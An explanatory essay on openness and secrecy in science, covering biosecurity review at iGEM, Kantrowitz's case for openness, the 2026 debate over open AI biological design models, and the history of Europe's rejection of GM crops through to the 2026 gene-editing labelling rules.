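iGEM gives thousands of students the means to engineer microbes, and it reviews their plans to manage the risk. Alexanian looks at all the projects, advises the teams and makes sure their precautions are adequate. She has no common standard to apply. For example, some human cancer cells used in laboratories contain part of a virus's genome, and countries regulate such cells completely differently. The risk depends on details such as whether the viral fragment could combine with something else in the experiment.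 Alexanian, who is not a biologist, says she sometimes feels a little out of her depth.

iGEM's review has an advantage over the review of a finished paper because a team can still change its experiment. But iGEM has unusual leverage because students want to compete, whereas someone who builds the same organism in a garage has no reason to ask for advice.

A shared biological part is also less useful than shared software. Microbes tend to discard an added gene within a few generations unless they benefit from keeping it, and Alexanian describes bioengineers who expect many attempts to fail for reasons they may never learn. This is one reason some scientists think it is safe to publish biological designs.

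### The "weapon of openness"

Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College in the United States, made a more ambitious argument for openness, which he defined as public access to the information needed for public decisions. His paper's title, "The Weapon of Openness", came from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz accepted that openness also helps adversaries, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more from it than its adversaries do, and so keeps its technical lead.

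Kantrowitz thought secrecy damages technical work partly because a new idea rarely wins support inside a hierarchy until outsiders have taken it up, which they can't do if the idea is secret. He also thought secrecy makes some errors very hard to correct. People can fix ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people want to keep what he called "cherished" errors for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side wins.

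Secrecy can also hide misconduct. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz thought this list described how people actually use secrecy. Once staff see that a colleague has hidden a failure and got away with it, they do the same, and the organisation slowly gets worse at its job.

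Kantrowitz argued that secrecy had worked in the Second World War because the damage it does had not had time to spread. The wartime laboratories were new and recruited people whose habits came from open science. He thought the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

Kantrowitz's best example comes from codes. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because he feared it would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this implied the best secret experts in those countries would miss something that a few people working openly would find. The same might be true of the United States, so he wanted small, unclassified research programmes that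 ran separately from the secret ones.

He would still have kept secret the positions of submarines and the designs of decoys meant to fool missile defences, while opening up the basic science behind them. He also warned that researchers, himself included, are biased towards openness because they build their careers on publishing.

*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic review on an online forum, complains that Kantrowitz offers few examples and even fewer sources. The reviewer also notes that private companies usually develop products in secret without collapsing. Kantrowitz could answer that a company with a bad product loses customers, whereas a secret government project may have neither customers nor critics.

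A commenter on the review raised a harder problem, which is that the NSA and the big defence contractors have worked in secret for decades and do not look obviously worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of breaking codes, years before public researchers did, which counts against Kantrowitz in the field he chose as his example. The reviewer and the commenter agreed that the main question is whether the harm from secrecy keeps growing or stays about the same. If it keeps growing, every secret programme eventually becomes a mistake, but if it stays the same, a permanent secret may be worth the harm. Neither had evidence that could settle this.

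The argument also applies less well to pathogens than to missiles. A country with many good scientists may gain more from shared knowledge than its rival does, which is what matters in an arms race. But one successful attacker or one careless laboratory can start an epidemic, however much everyone else has gained. The idea of cherished errors applies more widely. A laboratory that has had an accident, or an agency that has approved a bad experiment, can cite security as a reason not to disclose it.

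### Why biologists cannot simply copy computer security

Computer security researchers have a routine for disclosing dangerous findings. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The researcher publishes once the maker has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, the company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have little reason to fix it. Users learn from the publication that they should update, and other programmers can use it to avoid the same mistake.

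Biologists who want to follow this routine face several difficulties:

| | Flaw in a program | Dangerous finding about a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | Usually the company that wrote the program | Often nobody in particular |
| What the repair is | A software update | A vaccine, a drug or better detection |
| How long it takes | Days to months | Usually years, and sometimes there is no repair |
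| How it reaches people | They download it | Factories make it, and people have to accept it |

The coronavirus vaccines were developed extraordinarily quickly by medical standards, but they still took most of a year, during which the virus spread around the world. Another forum post, *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, strongly supports open source in general but raises the concern that attack will outpace defence in the long run. Engineers can strengthen computer networks, but human bodies will stay roughly as vulnerable as they are now.

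Some weaknesses in biosecurity are in software, and the routine works better for those. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that Microsoft quickly released patches for the weakness it had found in DNA screening. The sensitive data still stayed under managed access. This departs from the usual practice of full disclosure after a repair, but it makes sense if the patches were only partly effective.

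The commenter on Kantrowitz doubted that delay always works well even for software, because defenders who withhold their discoveries cannot learn from one another, while criminals trade tips freely. But if the defenders are much more skilled than the attackers, their publications may give the attackers ideas they would never have had. The commenter thought biological terrorism might be such a case, and said that al-Qaeda began exploring it after learning that the United States was worried about it.

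### The 2026 debate over open biological models

AI models can now predict the shape of a protein, design a new one or write a whole genome, and most of these models are open source. For example, the makers of Evo 2 released its code and the technical information others need to build on it, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers used an open-source model to design new viruses and then made them in the laboratory. The viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, and their designers hope that similar ones could treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

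A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a biological model cannot recognize its user's intent or refuse any request. Most protection therefore has to come from controls outside the model, and releasing the model openly removes control over who has it.

Defenders of open models reply that a design is harmless until someone makes it, and that laboratory work remains the main barrier to misuse. Rosetta Commons cites a US National Academies report, which found that AI does not solve the problem of physically producing and testing a pathogen. Scientists also lack good data linking a virus's genetic sequence to how easily it spreads or how ill it makes people. When researchers made proteins that AI had redesigned to evade DNA screening, simple proteins often still worked but enzymes did not. NTI's *AIxBio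 Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) adds that biological models still poorly predict the effects of viral mutations.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 LLMs and the others with the internet but no AI. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, only 5 to 7 per cent of either group completed the three core tasks, and the LLMs made no significant difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. This is plausible, because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

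If the two groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each finished the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The trial also tested chatbots rather than design tools, and its models are now more than a year old.

A later analysis by SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic risks, and the research institute RAND makes the result less reassuring. Researchers read the participants' conversations with the LLMs and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Incorrect advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, therefore held the novices back, and a more accurate model might help them more. In a written test of laboratory troubleshooting in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists.

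The trial provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, and most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about them. A disgruntled virologist might gain much more from a tool that designs a virus than from help with basic laboratory skills. The horsepox team had bought the DNA for its virus for about $100,000.

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This suggests that few people with the skill to carry out an attack want to. It also makes the difficulty of laboratory work a more important safeguard, because a tool that let unskilled people do that work would give the ability to a much larger group, including some who do want to cause harm.

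Many scientists think open models help defenders more than attackers, since the same software can design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Like attackers, defenders have to make and test the model's designs in a laboratory, which slows them down. They also have to show that the results are safe, which attackers don't have to do. But defenders have far more laboratories, money and staff, and can work without hiding.

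If making the pathogen is the hard part, governments could leave the models open and control the supply of DNA. More than 130 scientists, many of them protein designers, took roughly this approach in an open letter. They promised to avoid dangerous research and to be selective about their DNA suppliers, The Decoder reported. In February 2026 no American law required suppliers to screen their orders, but later that year the government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

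Screening alone is unlikely to be enough. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she still wants obstacles at every stage, including managed access to models. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* says that building a virus from an AI design, though not trivial, keeps getting easier. A developer who releases a model because the laboratory work is hard cannot withdraw it once that work becomes easy.

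Developers do not currently seem to base decisions about how open to make biological tools on risk. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, found no correlation between how open a tool was and how much harm it could do. Someone who supports openness for most tools could still object to making these decisions without regard to risk.

### Is "dual use" a useful label?

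American policymakers have decided what needs oversight by applying the label "dual use" to a small class of research, mostly on known pathogens, and have left nearly everything else alone. Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments handle security in science, argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that this approach is mistaken, that all research is dual use, and that the label directs attention to the wrong places.

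His main example is the drug company where Sean Ekins and his colleagues tested whether their AI could design chemical weapons. In under six hours, the AI produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola for years, but wrote that the possibility of such misuse "had never previously struck us" until a security conference invited them to speak. A policy built around a list of pathogens would not have covered their software.

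Evans argues that officials focus mostly on research they already know to be worrying, so a new danger is most likely to appear where nobody is looking. He still considers lists of known threats essential, but wants scientists and funders to think about security in every project from the design stage. He praises iGEM for training 6,000 students a year to consider the social context of their designs. He also points to the Joint Genome Institute, an American government laboratory that includes experts in security, ethics and law when it reviews proposals.

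Evans argues for wider attention rather than publishing everything. He even suggests reconsidering the presidential directive that exempts basic research from security controls unless the government classifies it. But his argument weakens the claim that restricting a narrow area of biology would let the rest stay open safely, because experts define that area by the hazards they already know.

If a label covers all research, a busy reviewer can no longer use it to decide where to look. Alexanian can examine every iGEM project, but nobody could examine every paper on arXiv. It would be more practical to ask every scientist a few simple questions about misuse and keep the burdensome controls for a small number of projects. The five questions from the British synthetic biology dialogue would be a reasonable start.

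### When openness is hardest to defend

The case for publishing is weakest when misuse is easier than defence and nobody else would soon find the same information. Publication mostly helps defenders when defence is easy, and withholding a discovery achieves little if other people are about to make it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly suggests judging the release of AI models that anyone can download by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing technology already allows.

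| | Others would soon find it | Others would probably not find it soon |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can respond quickly | Publish after a short delay, as with many software flaws | Wait until the defence is ready, as with the botulinum toxin |
| Defenders need years | Secrecy buys little time, as perhaps with bird flu and horsepox | Openness is hardest to defend, as with new data on what makes a virus more dangerous that few laboratories could produce |

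How long a discovery must stay secret to protect people depends on how long the defence takes to develop. If a vaccine takes two years and other laboratories need ten to repeat the discovery, secrecy could protect people until the vaccine exists. But secrecy delays the danger by only six months if other laboratories can repeat the discovery in that time, and fewer scientists spend those months working on a vaccine that may take ten years.

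People often have to guess at both numbers. In the bird flu dispute there was some evidence, because two teams in different countries had altered the virus in similar ways at about the same time. A third team might not have been far behind, so removing the methods from the two papers was less likely to keep them secret for long.

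## Did secrecy cause the rejection of GM crops in Europe?

Critics of GM crops complained that companies had put a new kind of food on sale without telling the people who would eat it, whereas the bird flu dispute was about whether scientists should hide a method. Americans got the same crops with just as little disclosure, and within ten years American farmers were growing them on most of their soy, cotton and maize fields. This makes it harder to conclude, as many people have, that secrecy turned Europe against the technology and that a more open industry would have fared better.

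### A labelled tomato and an unlabelled bean

Calgene, a small Californian company, began selling the first GM food, a tomato with a longer shelf life, in May 1994. The wrapper carried a label and a telephone number for questions, and shops had brochures explaining how the company had engineered the tomato. According to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), a history written for the Sentience Institute, an American research group, the tomato stayed in demand. It failed because Calgene's geneticists knew little about the fruit trade. They packed some trucks so badly that workers had to shovel the tomatoes out, and the company never made a profit on them.

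In Britain, Zeneca was just as open about a paste made from GM tomatoes. The company cultivated journalists and food businesses beforehand, and labelled the cans as the product of genetically altered tomatoes although no law required it. Its advertising presented the technology as a selling point. Through the summer of 1996 the paste outsold all its competitors. It was also cheaper by weight than ordinary paste, so the label does not fully explain its sales.

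The next GM food to reach Europe was soy. Monsanto, an American chemicals and seed company, had developed a soybean that survives the weedkiller Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. From 1996, American merchants mixed these beans with ordinary ones and shipped them to Europe in bulk, without labels. Soy goes into bread, margarine, chocolate and many other processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid it.

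Simon Best, who directed Zeneca's biotechnology projects, had warned Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, that shipping the beans as a surprise would be "a huge disaster". He wanted Monsanto to label the beans or start explaining them, because otherwise the food companies would not back Monsanto. Shapiro answered that his staff in Europe thought the warning was exaggerated, and that they had talked to the right people in every government. They had won over the officials, and European governments voted to accept the beans in March 1996.

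Five days later, the British government revealed that people had died from a disease linked to mad cow disease. Officials had told the public that beef was safe. The crisis discredited the regulators whose approval Monsanto was relying on, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. That November the French newspaper *Libération* warned of "mad soya" in a front-page headline.

Over the next three years, opposition to GM food rose in all 16 countries that Mohorčich lists, but by very different amounts:

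| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% |
| Britain | 33% | just over 50% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% |

Monsanto tried to recover with advertisements in Britain, promising that GM crops would make "a tomorrow without hunger" possible. Many people found the claim overblown. The advertisements also made the company better known, so campaigners could now attack it and the technology together.

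### The Pusztai affair

In August 1998, Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, told a British television programme that rats had suffered stunted growth and weakened immune systems after eating GM potatoes. The potatoes, which were not on sale as food, contained a snowdrop gene for a protein that harms insects. He had not yet published the results. The institute first supported him, then suspended him and barred him from speaking about the work.

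In February 1999 a group of scientists publicly defended him, and the story dominated British newspapers for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the data that June. It found flaws in the design, conduct and analysis of the experiments and said that nobody should draw conclusions from them. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published part of the work in October, although its reviewers disagreed about whether it should.

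Pusztai had announced an alarming result before other scientists could check it. But the institute made a weak experiment look like a suppressed discovery by silencing him, and people who already suspected a cover-up had no way to judge the data. Publishing the full results early would probably have exposed their weaknesses sooner. The affair cannot have started the rejection, though, because the first British supermarket to turn against GM ingredients did so months before the broadcast.

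### How shops and governments turned

That supermarket was Iceland, a British chain known for frozen food. In 1998 it announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and almost every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Britain and on the continent followed. The shops that had sold Zeneca's tomato paste also dropped it once public opinion had changed, even though it was clearly labelled and had been popular.

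Mohorčich, drawing on work by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, attributes the shops' influence to mergers in the 1980s and 1990s, which left Europe with a few powerful supermarket chains that competed fiercely over the quality of their food. The chains could tell manufacturers what to put in a product, and the manufacturers could pass the demand on to grain merchants and farmers. Because other suppliers offered non-GM soy, a chain that expected even 2 per cent of its customers to leave over GM soy, and none to come in for it, had a clear reason to avoid it. Some farmers outside Europe then stopped planting GM crops because they feared that European buyers would refuse the harvest.

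Campaigners also targeted the approval system. A company needed national governments' agreement to sell a GM crop in the European Union, and any government could object or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already cautious. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave officials there scientific papers and put them in touch with sympathetic scientists. One activist recalled that the companies' applications were so sketchy that they were easy to criticise. By 1998 the requests for information had halted approvals. France, which had recently supported the technology, pressed in 1999 for a formal suspension.

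The halt officially ended in 2004, but little changed. In 2010 the EU approved a GM potato for growing, but a court annulled the approval three years later. When Mohorčich was writing, the only GM crop European farmers could legally grow was one type of insect-resistant maize. Spanish farmers planted about 100,000 hectares of it, compared with 185 million hectares of GM crops worldwide.

### What reviewers found about safety

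Later scientific reviews did not support the fear that GM food was making people ill. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, involving more than 500 research groups. It concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reviewed some 900 studies for a 2016 report and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. They also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less. Cancer, obesity and several other conditions showed no pattern that GM food would explain.

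The comparison between continents is fairly crude, because Americans and Europeans differ in many other ways. The findings also apply to particular crops and do not guarantee that every future one will be safe. Still, a large health effect would probably have shown up by now.

Those reports came too late to influence shoppers in 1998, and an earlier one might not have changed many minds. The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues analysed surveys from Europe and the United States and found that people with concerns about gene technology thought mainly about whether it was morally acceptable and less about its risks, while experts tended to do the opposite.

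Patents were an early grievance. American courts had allowed companies to patent living organisms since 1980, and many activists objected to anyone owning life. People also objected that patents let companies charge farmers for seed every year and control who could breed from it. In 1995 the European Parliament rejected a law on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188. It passed a weaker version two years later, with some protection for farmers who save seed from their own harvest. Secrecy was hardly the issue, since a patent application has to describe the invention publicly.

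Other objections were about farming. In France especially, campaigners presented GM crops as the next stage of an industrial agriculture that was destroying small farms. The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, justified destroying one trial of GM oilseed rape partly on the grounds that it was only 500 metres from a field producing ordinary seed. Researchers had thought of such trials as an early part of laboratory work, far from any consumer, but to a neighbour whose crop might receive the pollen, the release had already happened. Organic farmers had a direct financial interest, because they could lose their certification if GM material got into their harvest.

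A company could have published all its safety data without answering any of these people. Some would have wanted a say in whether farmers should grow the crops at all, which is a demand for open deliberation, and others wanted the crops kept out. By the time British ministers organised a national debate, "GM Nation?", in 2003, the supermarkets had been avoiding GM ingredients for years.

### The American comparison

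Americans had been eating unlabelled GM soy and maize for as long as Europeans had, and in larger amounts, but they did not reject GM crops first. By 2006, GM varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American soy, 83 per cent of cotton and 60 per cent of maize. This suggests that unlabelled food alone was not enough to turn people against the technology.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
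| Labels on early GM soy | None on the first shipments | None |
| Trust in food regulators | Low, and damaged further by mad cow disease | Higher |
| Supermarkets | Few and powerful compared with their suppliers | Weaker compared with food processors |
| What triggers special regulation | Use of genetic engineering to make the product | Mainly the properties of the product |
| Who could block approval | National governments as well as EU bodies | Mostly federal agencies |

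American opinion did sour slightly. In one series of polls, support for agricultural biotechnology fell from 48 per cent in 1999 to 45 per cent in 2005, while opposition rose from 41 to 45 per cent. But the shift was much smaller than in Greece, France or Britain, and it did little to slow the planting of GM crops.

Lack of labels may even have helped GM crops in America. Most of the crops became animal feed, oil, starch or syrup, which shoppers did not recognise as GM food. Foods that people eat directly did worse. Farmers stopped growing a GM potato after restaurant chains and caterers worried that campaigners would describe their French fries as genetically modified. Plans for a GM wheat also collapsed, and in 1999 Heinz, Gerber and Frito-Lay stopped using GM ingredients for fear of a backlash. So American companies with a recognisable product, a brand to protect and another supplier behaved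 much like European supermarkets.

Differences within Europe also suggest that secrecy was not the main cause. In a 1995 survey, 65 per cent of Swedes and 57 per cent of Germans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, against 39 per cent of Britons and 21 per cent of Americans. Only 22 per cent of Austrians said they would buy produce made insect-resistant through biotechnology. Monsanto's unlabelled soy had not yet arrived, so it cannot have caused these opinions. The shipments also did not affect every country equally, since the Dutch were part of the same market and their opposition rose by only three points.

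Mad cow disease explains the timing better, especially in Britain, where 63 per cent of people were willing to buy the insect-resistant produce in 1995. It also helps explain why official approval reassured Americans more than Europeans. But it does not explain the opposition in Germany and Austria before March 1996.

The lack of benefit to shoppers only partly explains why Europe rejected GM crops. Monsanto's soybean saved farmers work and money, but people eating margarine made with it noticed no difference. People were much more favourable to medicines made by genetic engineering. Opposition to these medicines rose by only about 2.5 points in Europe between 1996 and 1999, compared with roughly 25 points for food. But American shoppers gained nothing obvious from GM soy either. The lack of benefit probably mattered mainly because it made the soy easy for supermarkets to give up.

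Organised campaigns against GM crops existed in both Europe and America. They achieved more in Europe, where they could press a handful of supermarket chains and a few cautious governments. In America they won when a few large buyers could end a product, as with the GM potato. The campaigners still needed a grievance that the public would recognise, and Monsanto gave them one by shipping GM soybeans unlabelled after a competitor had told it not to.

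Secrecy therefore looks like a contributing cause in Britain and some other countries, rather than the cause of Europe's rejection. Monsanto's worst mistake may have been to surprise the food companies. Best's warning was mostly about them, and they could remove GM soy from the shelves within months. If Monsanto had consulted them in 1995, some might have defended the product, or they might have refused it earlier. Labelling would also have required merchants to keep GM beans separate, which would have made it easier for buyers to choose ordinary ones.

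### Does disclosure calm people or alarm them?

The European record gives a company reason to worry about how customers will react if it labels a product. Mohorčich found that public awareness of GM food rose by 20 points in several European countries from 1996, as campaigners publicised it, while support fell by double digits. He calls this suggestive but not proof that awareness caused the hostility, since a favourable campaign might have raised both awareness and support.

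Gaskell's study of newspapers supports the link. European coverage of GM food increased sharply before opinion worsened, but it was not reliably more negative than American coverage. He suggested that in disputes over technology, heavy coverage makes people more negative, regardless of its content. A reader who sees the subject in the paper every week may reasonably infer that something is wrong.

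Consumers tend to be more critical of GM food in countries with compulsory labels. This is weak evidence that labels affect attitudes, because a worried public is more likely to demand a labelling law.

Direct disclosure has sometimes made people more likely to consider GM foods safe. In an American survey in 2001, 29 per cent of people thought GM foods were basically safe and 24 per cent thought them unsafe. After interviewers told them that more than half of the products in grocery shops involved genetic modification, the share answering "safe" rose to 47 per cent, while the share answering "unsafe" hardly changed. People may have reasoned that they had been eating the food for years without harm. Europeans might have answered differently after mad cow disease, which had shown them that food they had eaten for years could still be unsafe.

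The best evidence on labels themselves comes from Vermont, which in July 2016 became the first American state to require them on GM food. A federal law overrode the requirement later that month. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after the labels appeared. They reported in *Science Advances* in 2018 that opposition to GM food fell by about 19 per cent in Vermont relative to the national trend.

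The comparison with other states makes it less likely that a national event caused the fall. But Vermont is a small state with an unusually strong interest in local and organic food, its law applied only briefly, and something else may have changed there at the same time. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a plain label always frightens people, as food companies claimed when they opposed the law.

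These findings may be compatible because people respond differently to news about a food and to a label on it. Shoppers learn from a news story that they may be eating something without knowing it, whereas a label lets them leave it on the shelf. The political scientist Ron Herring argues that people accept GM medicines partly because they encounter them only by choice, and psychologists have long found that people tolerate risks more readily when they have chosen them. This explanation would fit the Vermont result, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

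Secrecy cannot explain everything that happened in Europe. After the EU made labels compulsory, most manufacturers changed their recipes rather than label their products "genetically modified". Shoppers had more information in principle, but very few GM products to choose from. Compulsory labelling can therefore lead manufacturers to withdraw a product even if most customers would not mind it, because manufacturers respond to the customers who object.

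European concern about GM food eventually faded. In Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, the share of people who expressed concern about GM ingredients in food fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019. The real fall is probably smaller. The 2005 survey asked people to rate their worry about each subject separately, while the 2019 survey asked them to pick their main concerns from a list, so someone mildly worried about GM food might have chosen pesticides instead.

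Europe grew almost no GM crops in those years and sold few foods with GM labels, so people had little reason to think about the subject. The fall in concern therefore shouldn't be credited to openness either, and concern might return if the products did. Still, the figures show that hostility to a technology can fade even when its developers never win the original argument.

### What American shoppers still do not see

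The federal law that overrode Vermont's was the first to require such disclosure nationwide. It uses the word "bioengineered", and the agriculture department's rules let companies omit highly refined ingredients, such as soy oil, from the disclosure or put it behind a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), a press release from the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that brought the case, reports that an appeals court found both provisions unlawful in late 2025. On 3 August 2026 a lower court ruled that they would lapse by January 2028. The group estimates that the exempted foods contain about 70 per cent of all GM ingredients.

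Once companies have to name the refined ingredients, researchers will be able to study disclosure in a country where GM ingredients are common. Vermont's experience suggests consumers' reaction may be mild, but American manufacturers could still look for other suppliers, as European ones did.

A company's other conduct affects whether people believe what it discloses. Kavin Senapathy is a science writer who had defended GM food and accepted travel and speaking money from Monsanto's parent company. She described in *Undark* how she lost patience with Monsanto. *Forbes* had removed several of her articles in 2017 after it emerged that her co-author had put his name to work that Monsanto had ghostwritten. Monsanto had also kept a list of influential critics and allies, possibly in breach of French law.

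Senapathy still thought her scientific claims about GM food were correct, but she changed her view of the opposition. She had dismissed the butterfly symbol of the Non-GMO Project, which certifies products as free of genetic modification, as a trick based on bad science. She came to think it appealed to people who distrusted the food industry and wanted openness and some say in how the industry worked. By then the symbol was on more than 50,000 products with annual sales of over $26 billion. Most of the conduct she describes came to light long after Europe had rejected the crops, so it cannot have caused the rejection. But it helps to explain why better evidence on safety did not restore trust in the company.

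### Synthetic biology repeats the argument

A smaller version of the same dispute arose over synthetic biology products in 2014. Ecover, a Belgian company that sells environmentally friendly cleaning products, planned to use an oil from engineered algae in a laundry liquid. The oil would replace palm kernel oil, whose producers often clear tropical forest for their plantations. A coalition that included Friends of the Earth and ETC Group publicly asked Ecover to drop the plan.

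This product seemed easier to defend than Monsanto's soybean because it had an environmental purpose, nobody would eat it, and the algae grew in closed tanks. Participants in the British synthetic biology dialogue four years earlier had been fairly comfortable with engineered organisms kept inside a factory. But Ecover's customers paid extra for products they thought of as natural, and campaigners pointed out that the algae would be fed sugar, which also comes from plantations. The companies and their critics also disagreed about whether to call the process "synthetic biology". Most ordinary shoppers never heard of the dispute, so it is better evidence about campaign groups than about them.

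That May, food, farming and synthetic biology companies met privately to discuss how to get the public to accept their products. *Biotech Industry Cooks up PR Plans* (Perls, 2014) describes the meeting. Dana Perls worked for Friends of the Earth, which had obtained leaked information about it. The organisers invited her after some of the companies heard that the group intended to publish the information. She had helped run an open public forum on the same subject a week earlier.

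Her account comes from an opponent, and companies are entitled to discuss their marketing in private. Still, the organisers repeated two of Monsanto's errors. They aimed for acceptance before asking what people wanted from the technology, and they gave campaigners a secret to expose. Inviting people after a leak also creates much less goodwill than inviting them at the start.

### New rules for gene-edited crops

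Plant breeders can now use gene editing to make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from an unrelated species. Some of these changes could also arise through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants still fell under the GM rules, so they needed a full risk assessment and a label. The EU and England have since relaxed those rules, and in both places the main dispute is again about what to tell consumers.

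Under the EU law, adopted on 17 June 2026, plants fall into two categories. European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the differences:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a limited number and type of changes that could have occurred in conventional breeding | Those with larger or more complex changes |
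| Approval | A check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for other GM crops |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes |
| Label on food | No | Yes |
| Can countries ban growing it? | The law gives them no special right to | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming | No | No |

A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticidal substance cannot be in category 1, however small the change. The two traits that dominated the first generation of GM crops therefore stay under the stricter rules.

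Members of the European Parliament had earlier voted for labels on category 1 food as well. The Parliament's environment committee dropped this demand in January 2026, according to *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops*, a blog on crop regulation. The compromise is to list category 1 varieties in a public database and label the seed bags, so that farmers and food companies can keep the crops out of a supply chain. Shoppers who want to avoid the crops will have to rely on those farmers and companies or buy organic food. The law also requires applicants to declare relevant patents and sets up a voluntary code on fair licensing. Campaigners were asking for more control over patents in the 1990s, so these patent measures respond to one of their objections that safety data could not settle.

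The law came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The old GM rules continue until then. Eight GM-free food companies and four farming associations have already challenged the law in court, as the German newspaper taz reports in *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU*. They argue that counting altered DNA letters is a poor way to judge a plant, since a small edit can have a large effect, and that pollen will spread the new genes into crops whose growers have promised to avoid them. Slovakia has brought its own case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

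England acted earlier and required less disclosure. Its 2023 law created a class of "precision bred" organisms, whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding, and exempted them from the GM rules. The regulations implementing this for plants took effect in November 2025. A developer must get confirmation that a plant qualifies, and the government lists the plants in public registers, but the food doesn't have to be labelled as precision bred.

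Beyond GM, a campaign group, challenged the regulations together with two organic farmers and a food journalist. *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State for Environment* (Johnson, 2026), the High Court judgment, sets out both sides' evidence. The journalist, Joanna Blythman, said a shopper in front of a shelf cannot consult a register. Joseph Wookey, who farms 2,000 hectares in Wiltshire, said he must keep gene-edited material out of his crops to stay certified as organic, but would no longer receive notice before someone released it nearby. The government replied that the registers and existing seed lists provided enough information at the start of the food chain, and that farmers could protect themselves with ordinary measures such as buffer strips.

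The court ruled for the claimants on 4 June 2026 because of the advice given to the minister, not on labelling itself. Officials had wrongly told him that the 2023 law did not let him require labels, as Case (2026) reports in *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*. The court found that he might have chosen differently with accurate advice, according to FarmingUK's *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling* (2026). It accepted the claim that the decision was irrational, but Solicitors Journal's *Beyond GM v Secretary of State* reports that it rejected an argument that part of the regulations went beyond the minister's powers. The court also noted scientific advice that precision bred organisms pose no greater risk than traditionally bred ones.

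A minister who believes he cannot require labels has no reason to ask whether people want them. Pat Thomas, the director of Beyond GM, said the case had only ever concerned whether the government had investigated the consequences of dropping labels and traceability, not whether gene editing was good or bad. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* points out that without compulsory labels, organic businesses depend on suppliers to disclose voluntarily what they are selling.

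The judge left open what should happen to the regulations, and *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported in October that the parties would return to court the following month. By then the government had apparently decided to keep its policy of not requiring labels. GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid* reports, from court documents, that the farm ministry had a newly appointed minister confirm the policy within weeks of the ruling. GMWatch opposes the policy, and a government may lawfully make the same decision again once it has correct advice. But confirming the policy quickly and without an announcement was unlikely to persuade anyone that the government had reopened the question.

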